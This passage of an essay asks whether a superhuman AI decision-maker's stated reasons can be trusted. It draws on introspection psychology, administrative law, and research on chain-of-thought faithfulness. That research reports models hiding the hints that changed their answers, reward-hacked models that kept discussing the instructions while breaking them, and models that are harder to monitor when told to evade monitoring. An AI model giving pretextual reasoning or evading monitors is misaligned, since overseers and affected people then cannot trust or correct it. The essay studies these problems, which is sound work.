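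Dissents give outsiders a competent case against the decision, which they might not have been able to produce themselves. They are most useful when they expose a disagreement about how the economy works. The economist Gorodnichenko, writing about the Fed's historical transcripts, reports that policymakers disagreed less about the data than about what a change in rates would do. Other economists can test beliefs of that kind. Jeffrey Lacker, a former president of the Richmond Fed, is worried by the scarcity of dissenting votes. In *Governance and Diversity* (2024), he takes it, along with increasingly similar public statements, as strong evidence that the range of views at the Fed had narrowed. The gap between 22% and 7% is a reason for caution about that inference, because members may disagree in the meeting and still vote together.

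### The Bernanke review

British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, more than five times the Bank of England's target, and the Bank had not predicted it. Its governing board asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review how the Bank made and used forecasts.

In April 2024, Bernanke reported that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but so had those of other central banks and other forecasters in Britain. He was more critical of the staff's tools, which included outdated software and an economic model with serious shortcomings. His twelve recommendations included modernising the software, dropping the fan charts the Bank used to show the range of likely outcomes, and publishing alternative scenarios to show how policy might respond if the main forecast proved wrong.

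Part of the overhaul has changed what outsiders see. In May 2025 the Bank published two scenarios beside its main forecast, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation. Statements from individual members followed in November 2025.

The review worked because Bernanke had done a similar job himself and could compare the Bank's errors with those of other forecasters who had faced the same shocks. Without that comparison, he could have seen that the Bank was wrong about inflation, but he would have found it much harder to say whether a good forecaster would have done better. Someone reviewing a superhuman delegate could also compare its forecasts with events. But if the delegate missed a surge in inflation, the reviewer would have no equally skilled human forecasters to compare it with, and might not be able to tell bad luck from bad judgement.

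### Nine members or one

When the Bank of England's nine-member committee held rates in November 2025, four members voted for a cut and published their reasons under their own names. A reader who could not have built the case for a cut could still see that four well-qualified people believed it, compare their reasons with those of Governor Andrew Bailey, who voted to hold, and see which view later data supported.

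A single AI delegate setting the same rate could publish longer minutes that set out the arguments for a cut as fully as those for a hold. But it would have written both sides itself after choosing between them, and nobody of similar skill could vote against it and tell the public why. A government could appoint nine copies of the system, though copies of one model would probably share many of its blind spots. It could also have different systems argue against each other, which is a separate proposal with its own experiments.

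## Justifying a decision and explaining what caused it

A *justification* is a set of reasons offered to show that a decision is right or permitted. A *causal explanation* describes what produced the decision. One statement can be both, as when someone takes an umbrella because it is raining and says so. But if a single AI delegate set interest rates and wrote the arguments on both sides in its own minutes, readers could judge those arguments without learning which of them, if any, had led to the decision.

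The reservoir delegate could give a justification without a causal explanation, or the reverse. Its 400 pages on rock and rainfall might justify the choice of valley even if the delegate made that choice because it predicted the villagers would be weak in court. If the delegate instead published a log of every numerical operation between receiving the survey data and naming the valley, the log would be a complete causal explanation but would contain no argument for putting a reservoir there. A short causal explanation, such as "We chose your valley because you can't afford lawyers", could also be honest without justifying the choice.

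A reviewer can therefore test adequacy by looking only at the justification, but testing honesty also requires knowing something about what caused the decision. The usual way to find out is to ask people why they acted as they did, and psychologists have found that the answers are often wrong.

### Stockings, detergent and swapped photographs

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by looked at four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

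In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later had to name things such as a detergent. Those who had memorised "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide. Across eight such cues, memorising the word pairs doubled the share of students giving the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still remember the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

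Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what caused their choices, so they infer a plausible cause from general beliefs about why people do things. These inferences are sometimes correct, particularly when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, but an outsider could make them too. In one test, students read an extract from a novel, some with a description of a baby's messy crib and some without. The description made no measurable difference to the extract's emotional impact. Yet 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact, and those who had not read it predicted much the same.

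The passers-by did know which stockings they had picked. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) tested whether people would notice if an experimenter switched their choice. The experimenter showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

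Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% when those they claimed afterwards to have noticed are included. Independent raters found the reasons people gave for swapped faces as detailed, emotional and confident as the reasons they gave for real choices. Some participants mentioned features that only the substituted face had. Others revealed their original preference, for example by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn.

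Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap but felt too awkward to mention it. The experiment shows that people can fluently explain a choice they never made, but not how often they invent reasons when nobody is tricking them. People may also keep better track of choices they care about than of a preference between two strangers' faces.

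### What later research found

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people turned out to be no better. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argued that the data did not hold up once one allowed for participants' guesses about what the experimenters wanted. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), who invented the card trick, described the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article as mixed in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, because it was among the most cited in the study of consciousness but no experimental programme had continued its work. They offered choice blindness, their name for the failure to notice the swaps, as a way to continue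 it.

In a more recent criticism of the stockings study, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that researchers have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. A woman might know that she had felt each pair, compared them and settled on one, without knowing that its position had influenced her. This may be a good defence of introspection, but it does little to show that her stated reasons caused her choice, and someone whose licence application has failed wants to know what caused the decision.

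The strongest evidence that people's stated reasons can be accurate comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, each described by nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation was 0.80 in one version of the study and 0.86 in another, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. A sample of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44. When people chose between films, the average correlation was 0.57.

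Morris and colleagues also paid other people to infer the weights from a participant's choices. These observers did worse than the participants themselves, which suggests that the participants had some knowledge that an outsider could not get by watching. But only between 35% and 47% of participants correctly identified the overall method they had used to choose, and individual accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance.

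These results conflict less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate when the real causes were noticeable and plausible. The renters had nine relevant features in front of them and had been told to pay attention to how they chose. A planning officer working through a checklist is in a similar position. But if the order in which files reach her desk also sways her, she is more like the people choosing stockings, and her written reasons will probably omit that influence, however sincere she is.

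### A judge's hunch

In *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929), Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, described studying the material in a case, brooding over it and waiting for a hunch about who should win. The reasoning came later, in the written opinion, when he had to justify the hunch to himself and get it past his critics. He thought other judges worked in roughly the same way. If he was right, a published opinion justifies a decision but often explains poorly what caused it.

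Hutcheson was not confessing to misconduct, because his hunch came after long study and the law and the evidence could have shaped it. A judge who can't write a convincing opinion also has a chance to think again. But Hutcheson's essay is one judge's report on how his own mind worked, which is the kind of evidence that Nisbett and Wilson distrusted.

### The case for asking only for justification

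Even if officials can't reliably say what moved them, the law may not need that information. Olsen, Slosser and colleagues (2019), a group at the University of Copenhagen, take this view in *What's in the Box?*. For them, an agency explains a decision when it gives reasons that support it. Their example is a Danish benefit that replaces the lost earnings of parents who stay at home to care for a child with a serious, chronic or long-term illness. If the authorities decide that an illness is not serious enough, the parent needs to know how it falls short of the legal standard. The group supports research into how AI systems work, but objects to making mathematical transparency a condition of using them, because nobody imposes a comparable condition on human officials.

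*Thoughts on the Black Box* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by three of the same scholars, develops the comparison. Nobody can trace how a caseworker's brain produces a decision, and no court asks for such an account. Her reasons are legally sufficient if they connect the decision to its legal basis and let the parent appeal. On this argument, the human mind is also a black box, so an AI system's reasons shouldn't be rejected because the system is opaque.

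They propose a test based on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. A human official and an AI system each draft a decision in the same case. A senior official, who does not know which draft is which, finalises the more convincing one. The scholars admit that this would suit only a small set of decisions with many similar past cases, and that holding AI systems to the current human standard could entrench the vague explanations that agencies already give.

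Another limitation is that the test can measure only how adequate the drafts seem to the senior official, so a well-written pretext would beat a clumsy but honest draft. The test would also be of little use with a superhuman delegate, whose drafts the official could not reliably judge.

### Reasons that moved the decision-maker

Sarid and Ben-Zvi, in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, agree that brains are opaque but consider this irrelevant. They argue that administrative law requires *motivating reasons*, meaning considerations that a person believed favoured an action and acted on. For example, a woman who can't digest lactose might refuse a piece of cake because she wrongly thinks it contains milk. Her belief about the milk is her motivating reason, even though nothing objectively justifies refusing the cake. A description of her neurons would not contain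 any reasons.

A motivating reason is part of what caused a decision, but others can also assess it as a justification. Sarid and Ben-Zvi think people can usually state their motivating reasons, and that lawyers can criticise an official's reasons because officials think much as lawyers do. They contrast this with machine-learning systems that make a prediction, such as a person's risk of reoffending, but give no reasons for it. Language models now do give reasons, and researchers have tried to measure whether those reasons are the ones that determined the model's answer.

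In *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* (*Internet Policy Review*, 2025), Slosser and Olsen reply that only the quality of the justifying reasons matters. Even if an AI system has no motives, they see no legal problem as long as its reasons are as good as a human's. They argue that an official speaks for an institution, so she should reconstruct the institution's reasons and leave out her own. They add that people tend to fit explanations to what they have already done, and that this is one of the main reasons legal systems began to require explained and reviewable decisions.

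The experiments give each side some support. Sarid and Ben-Zvi are confident that people know their own motives, which fits the renters studied by Morris and colleagues but not the passers-by who chose stockings. Slosser and Olsen are right that people fit explanations to their decisions afterwards, but this does not make motives irrelevant. Witnesses also often misremember events, and courts respond by looking for better evidence of what happened. Slosser and Olsen's point about institutions is stronger, because a committee of nine may have no single motive. Even so, the US Supreme Court has overturned a government decision because it did not believe one official's stated reason.

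### The citizenship question

In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask whether people were American citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. New York sued, along with other states, cities and campaign groups. They feared that immigrant households would not return the form and that their areas could lose federal money and seats in Congress as a result.

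In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (June 2019), Chief Justice John Roberts and four other Supreme Court justices held that Ross's choice was reasonable on the evidence before him. Roberts then joined the other four justices in holding that the voting-rights reason "seems to have been contrived", and the Court sent the decision back despite finding it reasonable. Roberts wrote that agencies must give genuine justifications, "reasons that can be scrutinized by courts and the interested public". Sarid and Ben-Zvi cite the case as one in which the Court looked only at motivating reasons, but the Court also considered whether the decision was reasonable.

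The evidence came mainly from the government's own documents and officials. Ross had wanted the question since shortly after he took office in early 2017, many months before the Justice Department asked for it. His staff looked for another agency willing to make the request and tried the Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department's immigration-court office. Ross then personally raised the matter with the Attorney General. Commerce Department staff contributed heavily to the letter the Justice Department eventually sent. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of supplying the data, the Justice Department declined to meet.

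American courts rarely see material like this, because they normally keep to the agency's official record. They inquire into officials' thinking only after "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". The trial judge had let the challengers obtain further documents and question officials. Roberts thought the judge had allowed this too early, but that papers later added to the record largely justified it. Roberts also made clear that a stated reason is not a pretext merely because the official took office with a policy already in mind or had other, unstated reasons. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in part, objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason.

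The administration dropped the question in July. Roberts had not said what Ross's real reason was, because he only needed to find that the record did not match the stated one. Showing that a reason is a pretext takes less knowledge than giving a full causal explanation, which is somewhat encouraging for people who will have to review AI systems. But the villagers would need some equivalent of the Commerce Department's files. Sarid and Ben-Zvi point out that an algorithm never shows bad faith, so the usual test for looking behind the record could not apply to one. A court could instead check whether the system's logs match its stated reasons, if the operator had kept the logs and they were reliable enough to count as evidence.

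### Eight good sites

The following illustration, which is the author's own, returns to the reservoir to test the two views. Suppose independent experts agree that two of the ten sites are unsafe and that the other eight meet every legal requirement. The law requires the delegate to weigh cost against disruption but does not specify how much weight to give each. A reviewer testing for adequacy can rule out the two unsafe sites. The same test can't show why the delegate picked one of the other eight, because the delegate could have written an adequate case for any of them.

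Suppose the valley would cost £400 million and displace 60 households, while a site on a moor would cost £460 million and displace 20. Choosing the moor would spare 40 households for an extra £60 million, or £1.5 million per household. A delegate should prefer the valley if it values sparing a household at less than £1.5 million, and the moor if it values it at more. If values above and below £1.5 million are both defensible, then both sites are defensible. The delegate could pick the valley because the villagers can't afford lawyers, and then adopt a value of £1.2 million to justify that choice.

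Slosser and Olsen could answer that the villagers have no legal complaint, because the law permits this choice and somebody has to lose. That would be persuasive if the delegate had chosen by lottery, but much less so if it had picked the valley because of the villagers' poverty or race, or because the delegate's developer owned land nearby. The published justification could be the same in every case, so only evidence about what caused the decision would distinguish them. The harm could also accumulate. Over thirty years, a delegate could put every reservoir in a poor district even though each decision was adequate on its own, although the pattern might eventually reveal what was driving its choices.

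Causes matter least when the rules and facts leave only one possible answer. The Danish benefit is for parents of children under 18. If a parent claims for a child of 19, refusal is correct whether the caseworker applied the age limit or disliked the parent's surname, and anyone can check it against a birth certificate. Deciding whether an illness is "serious" takes more judgement, so the same dislike could decide the result without anyone noticing. Section 24 of Denmark's Public Administration Act takes this into account by requiring officials who use discretion to state the main considerations that determined how they used it. The Copenhagen view therefore works best for routine cases, which are the ones it was meant for.

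A delegate's freedom in practice also depends on which choices its reviewers can rule out. Suppose the law required the delegate to choose the safest of the ten sites, so that only one answer was right. If competent hydrologists could identify that site, the delegate's motives would hardly matter. But if none of them could follow the eighty-year forecast, a superhuman delegate might be able to write a case for any of the ten that no reviewer could fault. A test of adequacy would then rule out none of the sites, even though the law gave the delegate no discretion, and the villagers would have to rely on evidence about what had led it to choose their valley.

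## Whether AI systems state the reasons they act on

Researchers can run an AI system a thousand times on the same case, add or remove a single piece of information, and see whether the decision changes. If it does, that information influenced the decision, and they can check whether the system's written reasoning mentions it. A court that suspects an official of giving a pretext has to search her emails and question witnesses, because it can't have her decide the case again with one fact missing.

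*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a model's stated reasoning reflects what determined its answer. It is the same idea as honesty, applied to a chain of thought. Many researchers assume that chains of thought are faithful. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that a quarter of the papers it surveyed treated the chain of thought as a way of interpreting a model, and that the share was higher in medicine (16 of 42 papers).

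### Planting a hint

The usual test starts with a multiple-choice question. Suppose the model answers C. The researcher asks again, adding a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the chain of thought mentions the professor. The faithfulness score is the share of switched cases in which it does. Nisbett and Wilson used a similar design when they had students memorise the word pair "ocean-moon", asked them to name a detergent, and then asked those who named Tide why they had done so.

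Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and switches to the hinted option on 200 of them. Its reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of those 200 cases, for a score of 25%. But models don't always answer the same way twice. If 40 answers would have switched to the same options without any hint, only about 160 switches were due to the hint, and the score rises to 50 out of 160, or 31%.

Miles Turpin and colleagues started this line of work in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to the prompt, such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers. The models' answers followed the pattern, but their explanations did not mention it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned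 the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

Young gave the same six kinds of hint to twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download. Across 41,832 runs, faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its score better than its size did. Faithfulness also varied with the kind of hint. When the prompt made it look as if the model had already given a certain answer, and the model stuck to that answer, its reasoning mentioned the supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

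These scores cover the model's whole output, but people affected by a decision may see only the final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint. In 55.4% of the cases where a model had followed a hint, such words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. In another 11.8% they appeared in neither. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the extreme case, with hint words in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its 819 answers. A keyword search is crude because it misses paraphrases and can count unrelated uses of a word like "source", but the gap between the reasoning and the answers is too large to dismiss.

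### What counts as mentioning a reason

Suppose a chain of thought notes the professor's opinion, works through some chemistry, and arrives at the professor's answer. One judge might accept this as a mention of the hint, while another might object that the text presents the chemistry as the reason. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) tested how much such choices matter by applying three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search put faithfulness at 74.4%, a keyword search backed by a panel of AI judges at 82.6%, and a stricter AI judge at 69.7%. For one model, the panel and the strict judge differed by 30.6 percentage points.

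The 39% figure for DeepSeek-R1 has the same problem. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a replication on thirty models carried out largely by Redwood Research's automated research software, could not reproduce it. The score was close to the original with Claude 3 Opus as judge but much higher when the newer Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same transcripts, and nobody has an answer key to show which judge was right.

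The replication also found that all thirty models were more likely to mention a wrong hint than a correct one, by a median of 34 points. Part of this gap arose because models sometimes corrected their own mistakes on a second try, which looked like silently following a correct hint. Removing those questions cut the gap to 19 points. If the remaining gap is real, experiments with misleading hints overstate how candid models are about useful information.

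Measures that don't rely on a judge can also be wrong. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested one that records how much a model's answer changes when researchers remove the chain of thought. The measure gave the more faithful of two models the lower score.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, thinks people have drawn too gloomy a conclusion from the hint experiments. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (METR, 2025) points out that a model can use a hint like "the answer is A" without writing anything down. METR treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model usually needs for complicated reasoning, and thinks the important question is whether that reasoning shows up there.

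METR tested whether models reveal the clues they use by giving them maths problems that they had got wrong ten times out of ten, along with clues to the answers. Some clues had to be deciphered, such as a made-up email containing a brainteaser and a note that adding four to its solution gives the answer. If a model then solved the maths problem, it had almost certainly used the clue. In 21,272 runs with clues too complex for a model to use without writing out its reasoning, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its working nor mentioned the clue.

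That count uses a generous definition of faithfulness, under which reasoning passes if it shows every major step, even if the model claims that the numbers came to it in a dream. When METR required the reasoning to acknowledge the clue, models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. The generous definition makes sense for a safety team trying to catch bad behaviour, because the written steps reveal it. It suits the villagers less well, since they would call a false account of where a number came from a pretext.

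METR also had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the maths problem and the chain of thought, but not the clue, and judge whether the first model had used a clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It did well even when the reasoning was unfaithful, probably because a correct answer stands out when the working doesn't lead to it. A human reviewer could use that signal on the reservoir forecast only if they could tell a real derivation from a fake one.

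In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Jia and Mu tested directly whether the written steps affect the answer. They put an error into one step of a correct chain of thought, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong final answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The kind of error explained little of this difference. Numerical errors, for example, led to wrong answers sixteen times as often in difficult arithmetic as in the school problems. So the harder a task is for a model, the more its answer seems to depend on what it has written.

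Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence of reasoning at a time from the output of 16 models. On five of six tasks, deleting a sentence changed the answer from OpenAI's o4-mini 74% to 88% of the time. For a version of Claude Opus 4.6 answering medical questions, the figure was under 2%. Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning decorative, which may be too harsh. If two sentences each support a diagnosis, deleting either one will leave the answer unchanged even if the model used both.

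### A diagnosis that depended on the patient's sex

These results suggest that if a model needs its chain of thought to reach an answer, people can read its reasons there. Some researchers at Google DeepMind had proposed this rule, but Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues found exceptions to it in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (October 2026).

The researchers gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, patient records with 22 items of information and asked it to choose among ten thyroid conditions. They kept the cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning first. Then they removed one item at a time, ran the model again, and compared the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model is right in 500 of 1,000 runs when the record gives the patient's sex, and in 400 of 1,000 when it doesn't. Then at least 100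 of the 500 correct diagnoses, or 20%, depended on knowing the patient's sex.

The actual figure was at least 19% for sex and at least 24% for an item labelled "query on thyroxine". The chains of thought almost never included either as a reason. Many restated the whole patient record at the start, so the researchers counted an item only if it was part of the reasoning.

METR's clues probably take more thought to use than the patient's sex does. A model has to work through a brainteaser, so its working appears in the text, but a patient's sex can slightly influence many steps without being mentioned. Bürger and colleagues found some evidence for this. They took reasoning written without the item, added the item at the point where the model had settled on an answer, and let only the answer change. This produced 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine query, so most of the influence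 must have entered while the model was reasoning. They expect that influences needing many consecutive steps will still show up in the text. Their largest model had 31 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the leading commercial models may behave differently.

The reservoir choice could go wrong in the same way. The valley is the better site if sparing a household is worth less than £1.5 million. If a delegate were inclined to choose sites where the villagers can't afford lawyers, that inclination would only have to lower its estimate from £1.6 million to £1.4 million for it to choose the valley. This could happen even though every page of the calculation would be readable and the delegate would have needed all of it to reach its answer.

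### Clear and complete reasoning

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score a model's written reasoning on two properties, each from 0 to 4. *Legibility* is whether a person can follow the text, and *coverage* is whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. They don't try to measure what really happened inside the model, because they think nobody can yet do so. Another AI model does the scoring, using only hard problems that the first model got right.

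All five models that Emmons and colleagues tested averaged above 97% for legibility and above 95% for coverage. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99% and 98%. Chen and colleagues found that the same model mentioned its hints 39% of the time, but the two studies used different tasks and measured different properties. Good coverage means that a reader could get from the text to the answer, but the model may have got there another way. Emmons and colleagues say that their scores do not measure faithfulness.

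Coverage measures something closer to an explanation's adequacy than to its honesty. A skilled pretext would get full marks on both measures, because it would give readers a clear and complete argument for a decision made for another reason. Low scores are more informative, because nobody can check anything using text that is gibberish or leaves out half the argument. Developers can therefore use the measures to notice when their models' reasoning is becoming harder to read.

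### What training does

Developers train models partly by scoring their outputs and adjusting the models to produce more of what scores well. *Reward misspecification* occurs when the score rewards something other than what the developers intended. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) deliberately misspecified the rewards. In one task, they asked models to keep within a word limit but rewarded them for exceeding it. The models learned to write up to three times the limit, while their chains of thought were mostly about how to stay within it.

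Across three tasks and three models, a separate AI model that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the cases in which a model had pursued the rewarded behaviour instead of the requested one. No one had trained the models to conceal anything. The reward depended only on the output, so the models could keep discussing the instructions in their reasoning while their behaviour moved away from them. A reservoir delegate rewarded for decisions that survive appeal could similarly learn to pick places where nobody appeals, while still writing about the rock in its stated reasons.

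Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They had a model examine the training records, guess what the reward favoured, and put that guess into the prompt during training. Reasoning that had discussed only the instructions began to mention the reward, and scores for detecting the problem rose by 24 or 42 points, depending on the measure.

Training has had mixed effects in other studies. In Basu and Chakraborty's tests, written steps mattered most in models that had learned to reason by reinforcement learning (training by reward). But Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers made reasoning only modestly more faithful before the gains levelled off.

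In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". *Monitorability* is how well someone reading the chain of thought can detect a particular behaviour or influence. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes the statement from the model's system card, the safety report published with the model. In its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI adds that the evidence for the decrease comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions.

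Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and that Google DeepMind says its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier models, though still legible. Outsiders can't easily check these statements because the companies rely mostly on private tests. Many newer commercial models show users only a summary of their reasoning, and Davies and Bearman want qualified third parties to have access to the full chains of thought.

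### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also bypass the text and study a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a tool for this called the Jacobian lens. It measures each activation's average effect, across many contexts, on what the model goes on to write, as MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains. The researchers use it to identify concepts that the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. They compare these concepts to the small part of human brain activity that people can report and reason with deliberately. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) places these concepts in a band of the model's intermediate layers.

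Such a tool could give a reviewer a lead that the text does not. If the delegate's reasoning discussed rainfall while the lens repeatedly detected the concept of a lawsuit, the villagers' lawyer would know to ask about the lawsuit. But the lens looks for concepts that the model is ready to put into words, and most of a model's processing does not involve such concepts. The lens might never detect a diffuse influence like the patient's sex.

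A concept can also be active without affecting the decision. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, tested this by disabling concepts in five small models. They used a second network to separate the models' activations into individual features, and found those that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. Disabling these shared features made the answer less likely, whereas disabling other features chosen at random had almost no effect. How closely the two sets of features matched did little to predict how much the answer depended on them. Some features that affected the answer were missing from the written reasoning, so in these models at least, researchers could find an influence that the text omitted. Researchers must still correctly describe what a feature represents before they can interpret it as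 a reason.

### Knowing what to look for

The hint experiment works because the researcher planted the hint and so knows it is there. METR knew which runs contained a clue, and Yan and Hewitt knew which models they had trained on the wrong reward. Nobody has that knowledge in a real decision, and it is what the villagers would be trying to find out.

Bürger and colleagues' method comes closest to what the villagers need, because it removes facts that were already in the case. The villagers' lawyer could ask the operator to run the delegate again without the data on household incomes and see whether it still chose the valley. She would first have to suspect income, or else get the operator to remove every item in turn, which would take a lot of computation. The thyroid study and its companion experiments took about 5,000 hours of processor time on fairly small models. Removing the income data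 might not be enough, since the delegate could infer much the same thing from house prices.

Reviewers can test a stated reason without first guessing what the real one might be. They can delete or corrupt steps in the reasoning and see whether the decision changes, or look for reasoning that fails by the model's own standards. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found that a small percentage of responses to ordinary questions, with no planted hints, were unfaithful. Part of its evidence was that a model would call a step illogical when asked about it separately. These tests can cast doubt on a stated reason without identifying the real one, as the Supreme Court did with the citizenship question. Passing them doesn't show that the stated reasons are complete. The thyroid diagnoses also depended on the written reasoning, which still left out the patient's sex.

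Even if the lawyer guessed correctly and the operator cooperated, reruns would show only how often income affects the delegate's choice, not whether income affected its original choice of the valley.

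## Expert judgment that cannot be put into words

Tests of honesty assume that a decision-maker could have put its real reasons into words, but skilled people often can't. *Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that people show in reliable performance but can't fully put into words. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), the philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the example of riding a bicycle, which he could do without being able to say how he kept his balance.

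A superhuman delegate might have a great deal of expert judgment that it cannot put into words. Suppose the reservoir delegate picked out the valley from survey data the way a person recognizes a familiar face. If the villagers then demanded its reasons, it could honestly tell them very little.

### Faces, lasers and bicycles

In *The Tacit Dimension*, Polanyi summed up his view as "we can know more than we can tell". We can recognise one face among a million, he wrote, but usually can't say how. He thought this was because we rely on the details of a face while attending to the whole, and know the details only by relying on them in this way.

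People can put more of this knowledge into words than his example suggests. *Let's talk about faces* describes an experiment in which people worked in pairs. Each person saw one photograph, and the pair had to work out by talking whether both photographs showed the same person. They were right 72% of the time, about 10% below people who could see both photographs.

The sociologist Harry Collins found a harder case in the 1970s, when he visited British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* recounts that nobody managed it from written instructions alone, and that everyone who succeeded had talked to someone with a working laser.

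Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. *Relational* tacit knowledge goes unspoken only because of circumstances, such as someone keeping a secret or not realising what the listener needs to know. Much of what the laser builders lacked was relational. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of a language. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, but Collins thinks judging whether a loaf is good enough depends on what a community accepts. He believes people could in principle spell out the relational and somatic kinds, but sees no way at present to do so for the collective kind.

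Polanyi gave a formula for staying upright on a bicycle, relating the curve a rider must steer to speed and angle of tilt. No cyclist could use it while riding, but Collins suggests that a robot with faster reactions might, which in his view makes the skill less tacit. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that the formula describes the task of cycling, not what the cyclist knows. The objection also applies to the reservoir, since a future theory of fractured rock might show that the valley was a good choice, and so help with adequacy, without revealing how the delegate chose it.

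### Sorting chicks

Professional chick sexers separate male from female chicks on the day they hatch. According to *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987), experts can sort 1,000 an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each for less than half a second. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that in many cases experts claim to have no idea how they decide. One sexer, quoted in Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It’s Sexy Friday*, remembered a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel".

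Hatcheries can rely on expert chick sexers because the chicks grow up and anyone can then see who was right. At least some of the skill can also be put into words, even though the experts had not done so. Novices improved significantly when Biederman and Shiffrar gave them detailed instructions on what to look for in photographs of chicks.

Radiologists' ability to detect abnormalities at a glance may be harder to explain. In an experiment described in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, they saw breast scans for half a second and could tell better than chance whether a scan contained an abnormality. When asked to mark where it was, they did no better than chance, so they could not reliably point to what they had detected, let alone give a reason for their judgment. The ability is modest, however. With exposures between a quarter of a second and two seconds, they did the equivalent of getting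 roughly 64% to 69% right where guessing would get 50%. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) also found a weak signal, which unlimited viewing time did not consistently strengthen.

### When to trust a hunch

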